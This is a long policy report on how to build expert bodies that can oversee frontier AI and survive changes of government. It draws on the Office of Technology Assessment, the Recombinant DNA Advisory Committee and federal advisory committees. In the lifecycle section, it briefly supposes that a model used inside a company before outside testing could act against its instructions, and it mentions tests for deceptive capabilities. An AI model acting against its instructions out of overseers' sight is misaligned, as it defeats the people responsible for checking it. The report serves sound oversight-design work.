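# Designing expert oversight of AI that lasts: evidence from technology assessment offices and biomedical committees

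## What a standing expert body is and how to tell whether it has lasted

A standing expert body is an office, committee or board of specialists that studies one question, reports, and goes on to the next. Many governments have kept such bodies since the middle of the twentieth century because they often have to make decisions about technologies that few of their officials understand. The US Congress had one for technology in general, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. Britain has had one for fertility treatment and embryo research, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, since 1991. Both countries now have small ones for artificial intelligence, and a larger American one is under discussion.

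Some of the older bodies kept their influence for decades, some came to serve the industry or the government they were supposed to check, and governments abolished others. The lessons a founder can draw from them depend on what counts as lasting, which is not obvious.

### Commissions, advisers, reviewers and licensers

A one-off commission answers its question and disbands. In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow in fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee finished its work in 1984 with a report whose main proposal was a permanent authority, which Parliament created by an Act of 1990. Warnock's committee was too short-lived for its continued independence to be a concern, but the authority has had to rule on techniques that did not exist when Parliament set it up, under governments that had no part in founding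 it.

Standing bodies also differ in what they may do. An advisory body produces findings that others are free to ignore. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, wrote reports for congressional committees on the likely effects of a technology and the policy options, a kind of study called technology assessment. Those committees were its client, meaning the people whose decisions a body exists to inform and who can defend or abandon it. A body that does case review examines individual experiments, products or models. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent years reviewing proposed gene therapy trials one at a time. A licensing body also has a veto. A British clinic, for example, may not offer in vitro fertilisation without a licence from the Authority.

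### Influence, independence and durability

Influence is a traceable effect of a body's findings on decisions. The National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US Justice Department from 2013 to 2017, had some influence, because the department adopted its proposal that laboratories stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" in reports and testimony. *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), a Stanford Law School comparison of models for AI oversight by Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, describes the case.

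Adoption rates are a weaker sign. The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services has an advisory board that helps set the rules for shared police databases. The board reported that the FBI had adopted 96% of its recommendations in fiscal year 2025. Almost all of the board's members work in law enforcement. A rate that high may mean that the FBI takes the board's advice seriously, or that the board seldom recommends anything the FBI would object to.

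Independence is the ability to reach and state findings that the appointer, the funder or the industry dislikes. It can be observed only when such a finding comes up. Ten years of agreement between a board and its minister do not show whether the board is independent, because the two may simply have shared the same opinion.

A body is captured when the companies or researchers it should judge (industry capture), or the people who appoint it (political capture), steer its findings. The same event can prompt both accusations. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee and called the panel a "rubber stamp" for the pharmaceutical industry. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis that Scientific American republished in April 2026, reports that scientists and medical organisations responded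 that some of the replacements had a history of promoting vaccine scepticism, a position Kennedy has long held. An accusation of capture therefore proves little by itself. Better evidence comes from the body's findings, including whether any went against the people said to control it.

A body is durable when it keeps both influence and independence through changes of government and of technology. Durability requires more than Astrachan and colleagues' criterion of "organizational stability", which is continuity of operations, mission and expertise. A committee could meet that criterion for thirty years without ever telling anyone anything unwelcome. Hollowing out is the loss of staff, cases, publication or leadership while the body formally continues.

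The US Preventive Services Task Force is an example of this. It is a volunteer panel that grades preventive care such as cancer screening, and most insurers must cover services graded A or B at no cost to the patient. Between March 2025 and November 2026 it took up no recommendations, though it had not been abolished and was still listed among federal health panels. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes a year and a half of cancelled meetings, firings and staff losses, and a draft on vitamin D and calcium that had been waiting since 2024.

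The health department named eight new Task Force members in September 2026 (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026), and the panel met again on November 19 and 20. AcademyHealth thought the members asked the questions a rigorous panel should ask, and welcomed the livestream. But some members told the *Washington Post* that department officials had edited the panel's cervical cancer recommendation and, among other changes, removed references to race and ethnicity. Members asked whether the text could go back for public comment, and officials answered that the changes were editorial. It is still unclear who has the final say over what the Task Force publishes.

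### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Many American bodies of this kind work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which Congress passed after complaints that advisory groups had multiplied without consistent or transparent rules. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), sets out the main requirements. Committees only advise federal officials, who make the decisions. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented. Meetings are open to the public, with some exceptions, and so are the records. On paper, the Act also guards against both kinds of capture. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2015) explains that neither the official who appoints the members nor any "special interest" should have improper sway over a committee.

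The Act does much less to help a committee survive. Every committee needs a charter, the document that sets its task, membership and term, and may not meet until the agency has filed one. Under the U.S. Code, a committee ends after two years unless the President or the officer who established it renews it, or Congress has set a different term by law. Astrachan and colleagues mistakenly describe this as re-chartering by Congress. The executive renews the committees it created, and congressional committees only receive a copy of the charter. The official who receives such a committee's advice can therefore end it by letting its term expire.

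A founding statute partly protects a committee. An executive order cannot terminate a committee that Congress required, but if the committee's charter lapses, the agency that administers the Act classes it as "administratively inactive" and it cannot conduct business. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that the government also has a less visible form of control, because a federal officer must call each meeting, approve its agenda and attend.

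### Frontier AI and the stages of a model's life

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lifecycle oversight means scrutiny of a model at every stage from training to withdrawal. After training a model, the developer has its own staff use it before anyone outside the company can. Once the model is released, the developer may retrain it, loosen or tighten its safeguards, or connect it to new tools, and eventually withdraws it.

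The best-known American proposal concentrates on one of them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation. The industry funds it, and it makes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a public regulator. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.

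Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and starts using it in February to write the company's own software. It submits the model for testing in May and releases it in June. By the time the testers see the model, it has had access to the company's systems for three months, and it could already have acted against its instructions there or been stolen. In August the company retrains part of the model and lets it operate other programs, so the May test results now describe an earlier version. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, withdrawing the model is also a problem because nobody can recall the copies.

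Nguyen and colleagues argue that "point-in-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements". They would certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, and they want guaranteed access to internal models it has not deployed. At present companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time.

A check before release is still useful, because it comes at the last moment when a company can keep a model from the public. It is also far easier to define than continuous scrutiny, which would need more staff and better measurement methods than anyone now has. Nguyen and colleagues want any new body to state that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence. The check is one part of lifecycle oversight, and a founder who writes only that part into the charter will have to amend the charter later.

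### Five stress tests

Expert bodies can run smoothly for years when nobody has a reason to interfere with them, so the useful evidence of whether they last comes from times of trouble. Five kinds of trouble recur often enough to use as tests.

1. A new governing majority. People who did not create the body, and may associate it with their opponents, come to power. The forensic science commission's charter expired in April 2017, three months after a change of president, and nobody renewed it.
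2. A funder's withdrawal. The money may come from a legislature, a ministry or an industry, and each can stop paying. The tests can also arrive together: the Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding in 1995 because a new majority in Congress removed it.
3. A hostile appointer. Someone with the power to name and dismiss members wants different findings, as the vaccine committee's critics believe happened in 2025.
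4. An unwelcome finding. The body concludes something that its appointer, its funder or the industry would rather not read, and has to get it published in its own words. The US centre for testing AI models stopped publishing its reports in 2026, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre has met this test at all.
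5. A technology that outgrows the mandate. Gene therapy trials became common enough for NIH to end the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's case-by-case review. The opposite can happen too, when a technology acquires new dangers that the founding law did not foresee.

A body passes a test when it keeps both its influence and its independence. If it has never faced a hostile appointer, it has not been tested on that point, however long it has existed.

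### The bodies and what became of them

| Body | Dates | Type | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 | Technology assessment for Congress | Congress stopped its funding |
| Danish Board of Technology | 1986–2012 | Technology assessment for parliament and public | Lost its state grant; a private foundation continues the work |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | 1989– | Technology assessment for Parliament | Still working |
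| NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | 1974–2019 | Advice and case review | NIH ended case review and gave the committee a new name and task |
| UK Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | 1991– | Licensing | Still licensing clinics and embryo research |
| US vaccine advisory committee (ACIP) | 1964– | Advice | Health secretary dismissed all members in 2025; a judge halted the new appointments in March 2026 |
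| US Preventive Services Task Force | 1984– | Advice with legal effect on insurance | No recommendations taken up for 20 months; met again in November 2026 |
| US National Commission on Forensic Science | 2013–2017 | Advice | Charter lapsed |
| FBI Criminal Justice Information Services board | 1994– | Advice | Charter still in force after repeated renewals |
| US centre for testing AI models (now CAISSI) | 2023– | Testing of frontier AI | No permanent head; stopped publishing |
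| UK AI Security Institute | 2023– | Testing of frontier AI | Still working, on about eight times the US centre's budget |

### How far these cases can carry an argument

The sample is only eleven bodies, and they differ in country, client, powers and subject all at once, so no comparison between two of them isolates a single design choice. The selection also leans towards bodies that ended in a dispute, because a closure reported in the newspapers leaves testimony and scholarship behind, while a committee whose reports people gradually stop reading leaves very little.

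Closure is also more common than the famous cases suggest. Bloomberg Government's *Trump axes expert panels at historic clip defying agency advice* reports that, on average since 1997, 39 federal advisory committees closed and 47 opened each year, out of roughly 1,000. If every committee ran the same risk, about half of any year's committees would be closed within eighteen years. In fact the risk varies, and the count excludes the Office of Technology Assessment, which was an arm of Congress. Still, compared with that rate, the Office's 23 years look less like an early closure.

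Most of the recent evidence comes from closures under the Trump administration, which ended more than 100 science panels in 2025. The health department had 273 advisory committees that January, by the count in Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, and closed 77 of them, compared with two in fiscal year 2024. Most of these closures stem from one executive order, so they are good evidence of how exposed committees are to a determined president but much weaker evidence on the other stress tests. The figures are also incomplete. Agencies report their own data, and by July 2026 the records of terminated committees in the government's database had not been updated beyond 2024, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts.

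People disagree about why bodies close. A White House spokesperson called the panels redundant and said they had done little to inform policy. Carrie Wolinetz, who once ran NIH's science policy office, criticises the closures but told *Nature* that some panels become obsolete "vestiges". Some closures are therefore justified, and a design that made every committee impossible to close would be bad.

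The bodies that have lasted are the hardest for any theory to explain. The FBI's database board works under the same Act as the forensic science commission did. Like the commission, it can only advise and needs a new charter every two years, and its membership is much narrower. Yet it has lasted since 1994. Astrachan and colleagues suspect this is because police forces that ignore the standards based on its advice lose access to the databases, though they concede that the reasons are not entirely clear. A two-year charter gives opponents an easy way to end a committee but does not end one by itself, and the FBI's board may never have had an opponent who wanted to end it.

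## Deciding whom the body serves: the US Office of Technology Assessment

Opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment succeeded in ending it in 1995. Its history bears mostly on a founder's first decision, whom the body will serve. The law that created the office made Congress its client. Congress has 535 voting members, but a small number of senior ones decided what the office worked on.

### A board split evenly between the parties

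In the 1960s and early 1970s Congress voted on missile defences, supersonic airliners and the future of the Apollo programme. For technical advice it depended largely on the executive agencies that ran such projects or wanted money for them. Charles Mosher, a Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Distrust of President Nixon made the problem feel more urgent. That year's Technology Assessment Act gave Congress its own experts.

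*The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, describes how the office was governed. Six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, formed a board that set the office's policies. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed a director for up to six years and could remove them sooner. It could also consult an advisory council of ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies, but the council never had a clear role. Emilio Daddario, the former congressman who first proposed the office and became its first director, later called the council the product of "a hurried effort" to give the public a say.

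Party politics affected the office at first, even though its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Board members placed their own aides on the staff. In 1977 Daddario resigned as director amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, wanted the job for a long-time aide. A Republican also left the board that year, calling it a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to control the office, and Daddario denied that Kennedy had forced him out. *Science and Congress*, Adam Keiper's 2004 history in The New Atlantis, describes how the next director, the former Republican governor Russell Peterson, insisted on hiring and firing the staff himself. One senator threatened to halve the budget if he did. Peterson recalls answering that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. He won, and the staff no longer owed their jobs to board members.

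Congress gave the office $2 million in fiscal 1974 and $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, its last full year. From fiscal 1985 the office could employ at most 143 people, and it used contractors to supplement them. Over two decades it produced about 750 publications, from book-length assessments to workshop proceedings.

### From a request to a report

A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, though the Act also allowed the board to start one, or the director after consulting the board. To keep these requests from becoming too partisan, the office required the agreement of the committee's senior minority member. The staff usually consulted other committees with a claim on the subject, and then the board had to approve the work.

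In 1983, for example, a committee asked how people used polygraph (lie detector) tests, what scientists disagreed about, what laboratory and field studies had found, and what affected the tests' validity. The staff reviewed existing research rather than running their own experiments. They concluded that in criminal investigations the polygraph detected deception better than chance, but with error rates that could be considerable. They found no scientific basis for using it to screen personnel. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs, and The New Atlantis credits the report with a large part in that decision.

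A small team wrote each report, usually with an advisory panel that brought opposing interests together. The panel for a 1993 study of the cost of developing new drugs included company officials, economists and activists. A typical project cost about half a million dollars and took 18 to 24 months. Narrower studies could take less time. In September 1994 Michael Oxley, a Republican congressman, asked the office what it would cost telephone companies to keep their new networks open to lawful wiretaps, because the industry and the FBI had given Congress very different figures. By June 1995 he had preliminary results and expected the final report in July, as he told the House in a debate printed in the Congressional Record.

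### Options instead of recommendations

The reports set out policy options and their likely consequences, and left the choice to Congress. In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, former assistant director Peter Blair says that only the first assessment made recommendations, and that the office came to see this as a mistake. To recommend a policy, the staff would have had to weigh, for example, cheaper electricity against cleaner air, and engineers have no special authority on that. A recommendation could also have sided with one half of the board against the other. But one leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed "clear strategic advice".

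A list of options is not neutral, since somebody has to decide which options to include and which effects count. In a report for the Wilson Center, Richard Sclove argued that the office sometimes contributed to a misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. Blair concedes that readers could perhaps have inferred a recommendation from the way the staff presented the consequences. Still, the format suited a client divided between two parties, because members on either side could use the same report without having to reject its advice. A body that serves a single minister has less need to present options without recommending one.

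Offering options instead of recommendations also makes influence harder to trace, because there are no recommendations to check for adoption. Sometimes the effect was still clear. In 1994 the staff examined a Social Security Administration plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers. They judged the upgrade sound but said the agency had not thought enough about how it would use them. Congress worked from the staff's options and saved several hundred million dollars. One congressman put the figure at $368 million, enough to fund the office for about 17 years at its 1995 budget. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, deserves some of the credit because it had raised problems with the plan first.

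The office had one strong legal power that it apparently never used. Its board could subpoena witnesses or documents by majority vote. According to Blair, many board members in the 1980s already chaired the committees responsible for energy, science or foreign relations, and would probably have thought the office's use of subpoenas an overreach. When an executive agency was reluctant to hand over data, for example on the cost and performance of energy technologies, the staff asked a board member for help, who could, if necessary, issue a subpoena through a standing committee. The staff usually got what they needed, but they depended on having powerful clients who cared about the work.

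### Electricity and clean air

Blair's best example of a useful study is one on electricity from the 1980s, when Congress was considering whether to open the power industry to more competition. Only a few utilities were in favour, and others told John Dingell, who chaired the responsible House committee, that the industry would fall apart. The office's staff concluded that the system could technically cope if Congress moved carefully. Competition later increased, though the industry might have changed without the study. Blair ran the office's energy programme, so he is not a neutral witness. But Dingell was the client, and in the 1995 debate he called the office's help "absolutely indispensable".

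The office's work on the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s is better evidence about its independence. After the staff published their assessment, both sides of the committees writing the law could ask them to model how a provision would affect a particular state. Such requests suggest that both sides trusted the staff's figures, because politicians do not usually ask for more figures from analysts they suspect of slanting them.

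### The dispute over missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet ballistic missiles. The office published a background paper on it in April 1984, written under contract by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter examined lasers and other beam weapons in space and concluded that the defence was too unlikely to work as advertised for the public to count on it or the government to base national policy on it. The White House and the Pentagon strongly disputed this. A fuller and more cautious report followed in 1985. A third, in 1988, ran to about 900 pages in its classified version and concluded that the system could destroy at best "a modest fraction" of incoming missiles. Democrats used it in their effort to scale back the programme.

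The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had already published a critique in 1984. Heritage said the office's quality controls were as careful as those of other congressional agencies, but argued that at least one division had put discrediting the missile shield ahead of balanced analysis. It also accused Carter of disclosing highly sensitive information, and cited experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory who questioned his accuracy. Jack Gibbons, then the office's director, asked three analysts to review Carter's paper. They commended it and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it, but Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

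Defenders say the staff simply answered the question. Rush Holt, a former congressman, said in 2016 that the technology clearly would not work as claimed, "so they said so". Blair, who was there, describes a technical argument about whether the system would work as first conceived, and says the evidence was fairly clear.

The critics had a point about procedure. Carter's paper was published without the usual advisory panel, and its judgment about the proper basis for national policy came close to a recommendation, which the office otherwise avoided. But those shortcuts do not explain the paper's pessimism, since the much longer 1988 study was pessimistic too. At the time, the office could publish unwelcome findings and still keep its funding from Congress. It released three such reports while Republicans held the White House and, until 1987, the Senate.

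### How Congress closed the office

In 1993 a handful of conservatives in Congress made the first attempt to end the office's funding, which failed. Roger Herdman became director that year. Board members warned him that money would get tighter and that reports had to come sooner, and he cut the number of managers. In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers after campaigning partly on a promise to cut Congress's own spending.

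In June 1995 the House Appropriations Committee sent the bill for Congress's own budget to the floor with no money for the office. On June 21 Vic Fazio, a Democrat, moved to restore $18.6 million. Amo Houghton, a Republican on the office's board, instead proposed giving $15 million to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions, so that it could take over the office's work. The money would come from the rest of the Library of Congress, to which the Service belongs.

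Accounts differ on what happened to Houghton's plan. The Congressional Research Service writes in its history that the plan did not pass, but also quotes a Senate committee report according to which the House adopted it. The Congressional Record's transcript of June 22, *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), and the transcript of the day before settle the question by showing that the House voted on the plan three times.

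| Date in 1995 | Question | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 21 | House: replace Fazio's amendment with Houghton's plan | 228–201 | Passed |
| June 21 | House: put Houghton's plan into the bill | 213–214 | Failed; the House cancelled this vote the next day |
| June 22 | House: the same question again | 220–204 | Passed |
| July 20 | Senate: set aside a similar rescue plan | 54–45 | Passed, so the Senate's bill still closed the office |

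About twenty members, nearly all Republicans, supported Houghton's plan over Fazio's but opposed it when the alternative was closure, and it lost by one vote. Democrats protested that the presiding officer had ended the vote while two of their members stood at the front with their voting cards out, which he denied. The next day the Republican leader, Dick Armey, defended the procedure. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that he also acknowledged that many members felt somebody had snatched their victory from them. The House then cancelled the result and voted again. The history's statement that the plan did not pass is true only of the cancelled vote.

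Before the last of these votes, Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the bill, told the House that Speaker Newt Gingrich "very strongly" opposed the plan. After losing the vote, Packard promised to fight to close the office in the conference committee, where members of both chambers would agree on a final text.

The Senate's version of the bill also closed the office. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to give it $15 million and merge it with GAO and the Government Printing Office by 2002. His co-sponsors included Kennedy and the Republican Orrin Hatch, even though Hatch had been so angry about a proposed study of population growth in 1979 that Peterson resigned as director to end the quarrel. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) records that the Senate tabled, or set aside, the amendment.

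The day after that vote, AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) predicted that all but one of the Republicans likely to sit on the conference committee would oppose keeping the office. According to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, the committee agreed on July 27 to close the office. It shut on September 29, 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, but attempts to fund the office again have failed, and GAO now has its own technology assessment unit.

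### Why it closed, and what that means for choosing a client

Packard made a reasonable case for closure. He argued that Congress should cut its own costs before anyone else's and that other agencies could do the essential work. He called the staff "good, solid professionals", but said that some reports had arrived too late to be useful and that the office had moved into subjects beyond science. He also said that it had refused to study the superconducting super collider, a particle accelerator in Texas on which the country lost billions of dollars. None of the office's defenders answered that charge in the debate. A legislature is also entitled to decide that it no longer wants a certain kind of advice, and an advisory body is a poor use of money if its client does not use its reports, however good they are.

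Duplication is nevertheless the weakest explanation. The Senate committee that closed the office refused to move its functions to the Congressional Research Service because the two had different purposes and methods, and a merger would do the Service substantial harm. If their work differed that much, the Service can hardly have been duplicating it. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than the office used to publish in a single year. This may mean that nobody else could easily do the work, or that Congress did not miss it very much. A founder can avoid some of this trouble by choosing a client who cannot get the same advice elsewhere. Congress was closer to that position in 1972 than in 1995, when think tanks and scientific academies were also offering advice.

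Slowness was probably the most frequent complaint, even among friends of the office. One former staff member replied that the office dealt with termites in the basement, not the wolf at the door. Slowness made the office harder to defend, but it does not explain why Congress closed it in 1995. The complaint was already old, and the National Academies, which Packard named as an alternative, often took longer. Slowness does matter for the choice of client, because a two-year study comes too late for a member who has to vote next month but can still help a committee that returns to the same law every few years.

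The timing makes most sense as a symbolic choice. In his prepared remarks, Packard called the bill an important occasion "in a symbolic sense". The office cost about 1% of Congress's budget, so closing it saved little, but the new majority could say it had abolished a whole agency. The same bill cut GAO by 15% but did not abolish it. The leadership opposed Houghton's plan even though it would have cut the office's budget by about a third.

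The founders had counted on Congress's rivalry with the executive to keep the office useful. In 1995, as in 1972, Congress faced a president of the other party, but this time the majority gave up its own experts. Congress as an institution could not defend the office, because the decision belonged to particular members, who valued a visible cut more than the office's reports.

The bill that defunded the office left funding unchanged for the Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from any member, so symbolism does not explain why this office was cut. Blair and The New Atlantis both point to its narrow base of support. The office worked for committee leaders, and most other members felt no connection to it. The 1994 election also brought in many new members who, according to Blair, did not know what the office was.

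The roll call of June 22 partly supports them. About thirty Republicans voted for the rescue alongside nearly all the Democrats, and very few of those Republicans had entered Congress in the 1994 election. Most of the Republicans who spoke up for the office sat on its board or chaired a committee or subcommittee. But the new Republicans were also more conservative as a group and owed more to Gingrich, which could have produced the same pattern. The office had the support of a majority of the House that day, but not of the people who controlled the next steps, namely the Speaker, Packard and most of the Republicans on the conference committee.

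It is hard to tell how much perceived bias contributed to the office's closure, because few Republicans gave it as a reason in public. According to The New Atlantis, many leading Republicans thought the office too liberal and still resented its missile defence reports. Gingrich called it a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats". Blair doubts that the missile defence reports were the main cause, though as a former manager he has an interest in that view. Not all Republicans thought the office was biased, since some as conservative as Hatch and Henry Hyde tried to save it, but the leaders' belief could have been enough to close it.

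The Act's rule on requesting studies connects the complaint about bias with the narrow base. The senior minority member of a committee could ask for a study, but the request had to go through the chair. Democrats had controlled the House for forty years, so no House Republican chaired a committee during the office's first two decades. The Republicans who took over in 1995 had paid for the office but had never been able to order a study from it on their own authority. They had equal seats on the board, but only three House Republicans at a time saw the work closely. After the 1994 election the House did not formally appoint its board members, according to the Congressional Research Service, although Houghton and Oxley still took part in the debate as members.

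Most likely, the new leaders wanted an agency to abolish and picked one that few of them had used. Old suspicions of bias made the choice easier, and the leaders could cite slowness and duplication as respectable reasons for it.

### What a broader client base would cost

This does not mean the office should have worked for everyone, since a staff of 143 could not have taken orders for two-year studies from 535 members of Congress. Peterson once drew up a list of long-term priorities with suggestions from more than 5,000 outsiders, and the committee chairs on the board objected because it competed with the studies they wanted. Adding more clients would have caused the same conflict. The office also owed much of its influence to the chairs, because their committees wrote the laws on electricity and clean air.

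The Congressional Research Service can serve every member because most of its answers are short. It handles about half a million questions a year, and one employee who had also worked at the technology office said that anything taking about two weeks used to count as a major project. A new body could write long studies for the committees that will legislate on a subject and give short answers to any member who asks. It could also let the minority order a few studies each year without the majority's consent. Blair would likewise keep the long assessments in a revived office but make its information much easier for ordinary members to get. These changes would take staff time away from the long studies, and the minority would sometimes order a study mainly to embarrass the majority. But when the minority next won an election and had to decide whether to fund or close the body, some of its members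 would already have used it.

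## Deciding what the body may do: advising, reviewing cases and licensing

The Office of Technology Assessment could only advise, and Congress eventually decided it did not need the advice. Founders who want a body to have more influence can have it review individual experiments or products, or give it the legal power to forbid them. Biomedicine has long used both approaches. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed experiments for more than four decades, but for about half of that time it had no say in whether they went ahead. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has had the power to refuse permission since 1991.

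### A moratorium, then conditions on grants

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. They also asked NIH for an advisory committee, and NIH created the RAC that October.

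The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions to replace it. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), a chapter of a report on the RAC's future, they decided that scientists would sort experiments by type and risk, match the safeguards to the risk, and keep postponing some work until they knew more.

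The RAC turned these conclusions into detailed guidelines, which NIH published in 1976. Each institution had to set up its own biosafety committee to check the work. Some officials wanted to issue the guidelines as formal regulations, but NIH made them a condition of its grants. An institution that took NIH money for any recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA research, including projects that somebody else paid for. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money.

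This arrangement was quick to set up and easy to change, and NIH amended the guidelines repeatedly without going to Congress. The penalty was also serious for a university scientist. One American researcher lost his access to NIH funding after NIH learned in 1980 that he had carried out the first attempt at human gene therapy in Italy and Israel to avoid the RAC. But NIH could not use this penalty against companies that had never applied for its grants. Members of Congress proposed several bills to turn the guidelines into regulations and extend them to private research, but none passed.

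By 2013, very few American gene therapy trials fell outside the RAC's initial review, because companies needed hospitals to run their trials and most research hospitals took NIH money. Funding conditions work less well when private developers can do without publicly funded institutions. For example, the US government now has rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. These rules bind only recipients of federal money, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

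### Reviewing gene therapy in public

By the early 1980s the fear of escaped bacteria had faded, and the RAC's attention moved to putting genes into patients. In 1982 a presidential commission called for more attention to the ethics of this. The Office of Technology Assessment studied the subject in 1984 and thought the existing oversight adequate, as long as the patient's children could not inherit the change. NIH responded to the commission with a subcommittee under an ethicist, LeRoy Walters, which in 1985 drafted more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer. The questions were ready well before anyone proposed a trial, which is rare in the oversight of new technology.

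The RAC approved the first trial in 1988, after a delay because the researchers were reluctant to hand over safety data. They feared that sharing the data would stop them from publishing it later. At this stage the RAC reviewed every trial that came under the guidelines, and the NIH director gave formal approval on its advice.

The procedure later became more selective. By 2013 a researcher sent NIH the trial plan with answers to the questions, and each RAC member judged whether the trial deserved a public discussion. The researcher heard the result within 15 days. A public review could go ahead if at least three members wanted one (in practice NIH waited for five), or if the NIH director or another federal agency asked for it. Members then sent written questions, and the researcher answered them and gave a short presentation at an open meeting, which NIH webcast. Afterwards the researcher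 and the local committees received a letter with the RAC's findings, which they did not have to follow.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the power to stop a trial. It regulates gene therapies as medicines no matter who pays for them, and has 30 days to let a new trial begin or put it on hold. Its review is confidential, and it normally does not disclose that it is considering a product until it has approved it. The local ethics and biosafety committees also met in private, so only the RAC discussed trials in public.

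### The cut in the RAC's powers and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

In the early 1990s the number of proposed gene therapy trials grew quickly, and many closely resembled earlier ones. Researchers complained that the RAC and the FDA were asking for the same information. In 1995 NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would take the lead and the RAC would publicly review only novel trials. A panel of outside experts appointed by the NIH director supported the change but thought gene therapy was still unusual enough to need public scrutiny. Brown's *Zooming Through Review* described NIH as "quietly moving out of routine clinical-protocol review".

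In 1996 NIH went further than its own panel and proposed to abolish the RAC. NIH explained in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that it had always given up oversight of each part of the field as that part matured. It kept the RAC because of public resistance, but took away the committee's role in approving trials.

Three years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified virus carrying a corrective gene. Investigators found financial conflicts of interest and poor reporting of serious side effects. Many gene therapy researchers had been reporting these effects to the FDA but not to NIH, and the FDA had not shared enough of what it knew.

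The RAC had reviewed this trial in 1995. According to Sheryl Gay Stolberg's 1999 account in the *New York Times Magazine*, a member objected to infusing the virus directly into the liver, and the researchers agreed to put it into the bloodstream instead. The FDA later told them to return to infusing it into the liver. Nobody informed the RAC, which did not meet for a year during its reorganisation. Using the bloodstream might not have saved Gelsinger, since the FDA's reason was that the virus would end up in the liver anyway. But the RAC could only advise before the trial began, and had no way to find out whether its advice was followed.

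NIH then strengthened the review it had tried to abolish. From 2000, the RAC discussed trials before the local committees did, so that the committees could use its findings. A group of RAC members met every quarter to review serious side effects across all the trials and look for patterns that a single hospital could not have seen. In 2004, NIH and the FDA opened a public database of gene therapy trials.

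### How NIH ended case review

The RAC publicly reviewed all trials in 1992, 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012, as fewer seemed to need public discussion. NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body of the national academies, whether the reviews were still worthwhile. The Institute's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) concluded that they were, but only in exceptional cases.

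It proposed a test with two parts. Other regulators had to be unable to review the trial adequately, and the trial had to meet at least one of three criteria:

- it used a new gene, carrier or delivery method for the first time in people;
- its safety data came from a new kind of preclinical test whose value nobody had confirmed;
- it carried possible toxic effects that were not widely known and were hard for regulators to assess.

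A trial did not qualify for review just because it involved a new disease or a vulnerable group of patients. The NIH director could still send a trial for review if it raised serious social or ethical concerns.

The Institute applied the criteria to three of the ten trials that the RAC had most recently chosen for public review. A treatment for children with a rare nerve disease would still qualify, because both the gene and the way of delivering it were new. A virus injected into the blood of brain tumour patients might qualify. A late-stage trial for head and neck cancer would not, although the RAC had picked it because nobody had used the product in the United States before.

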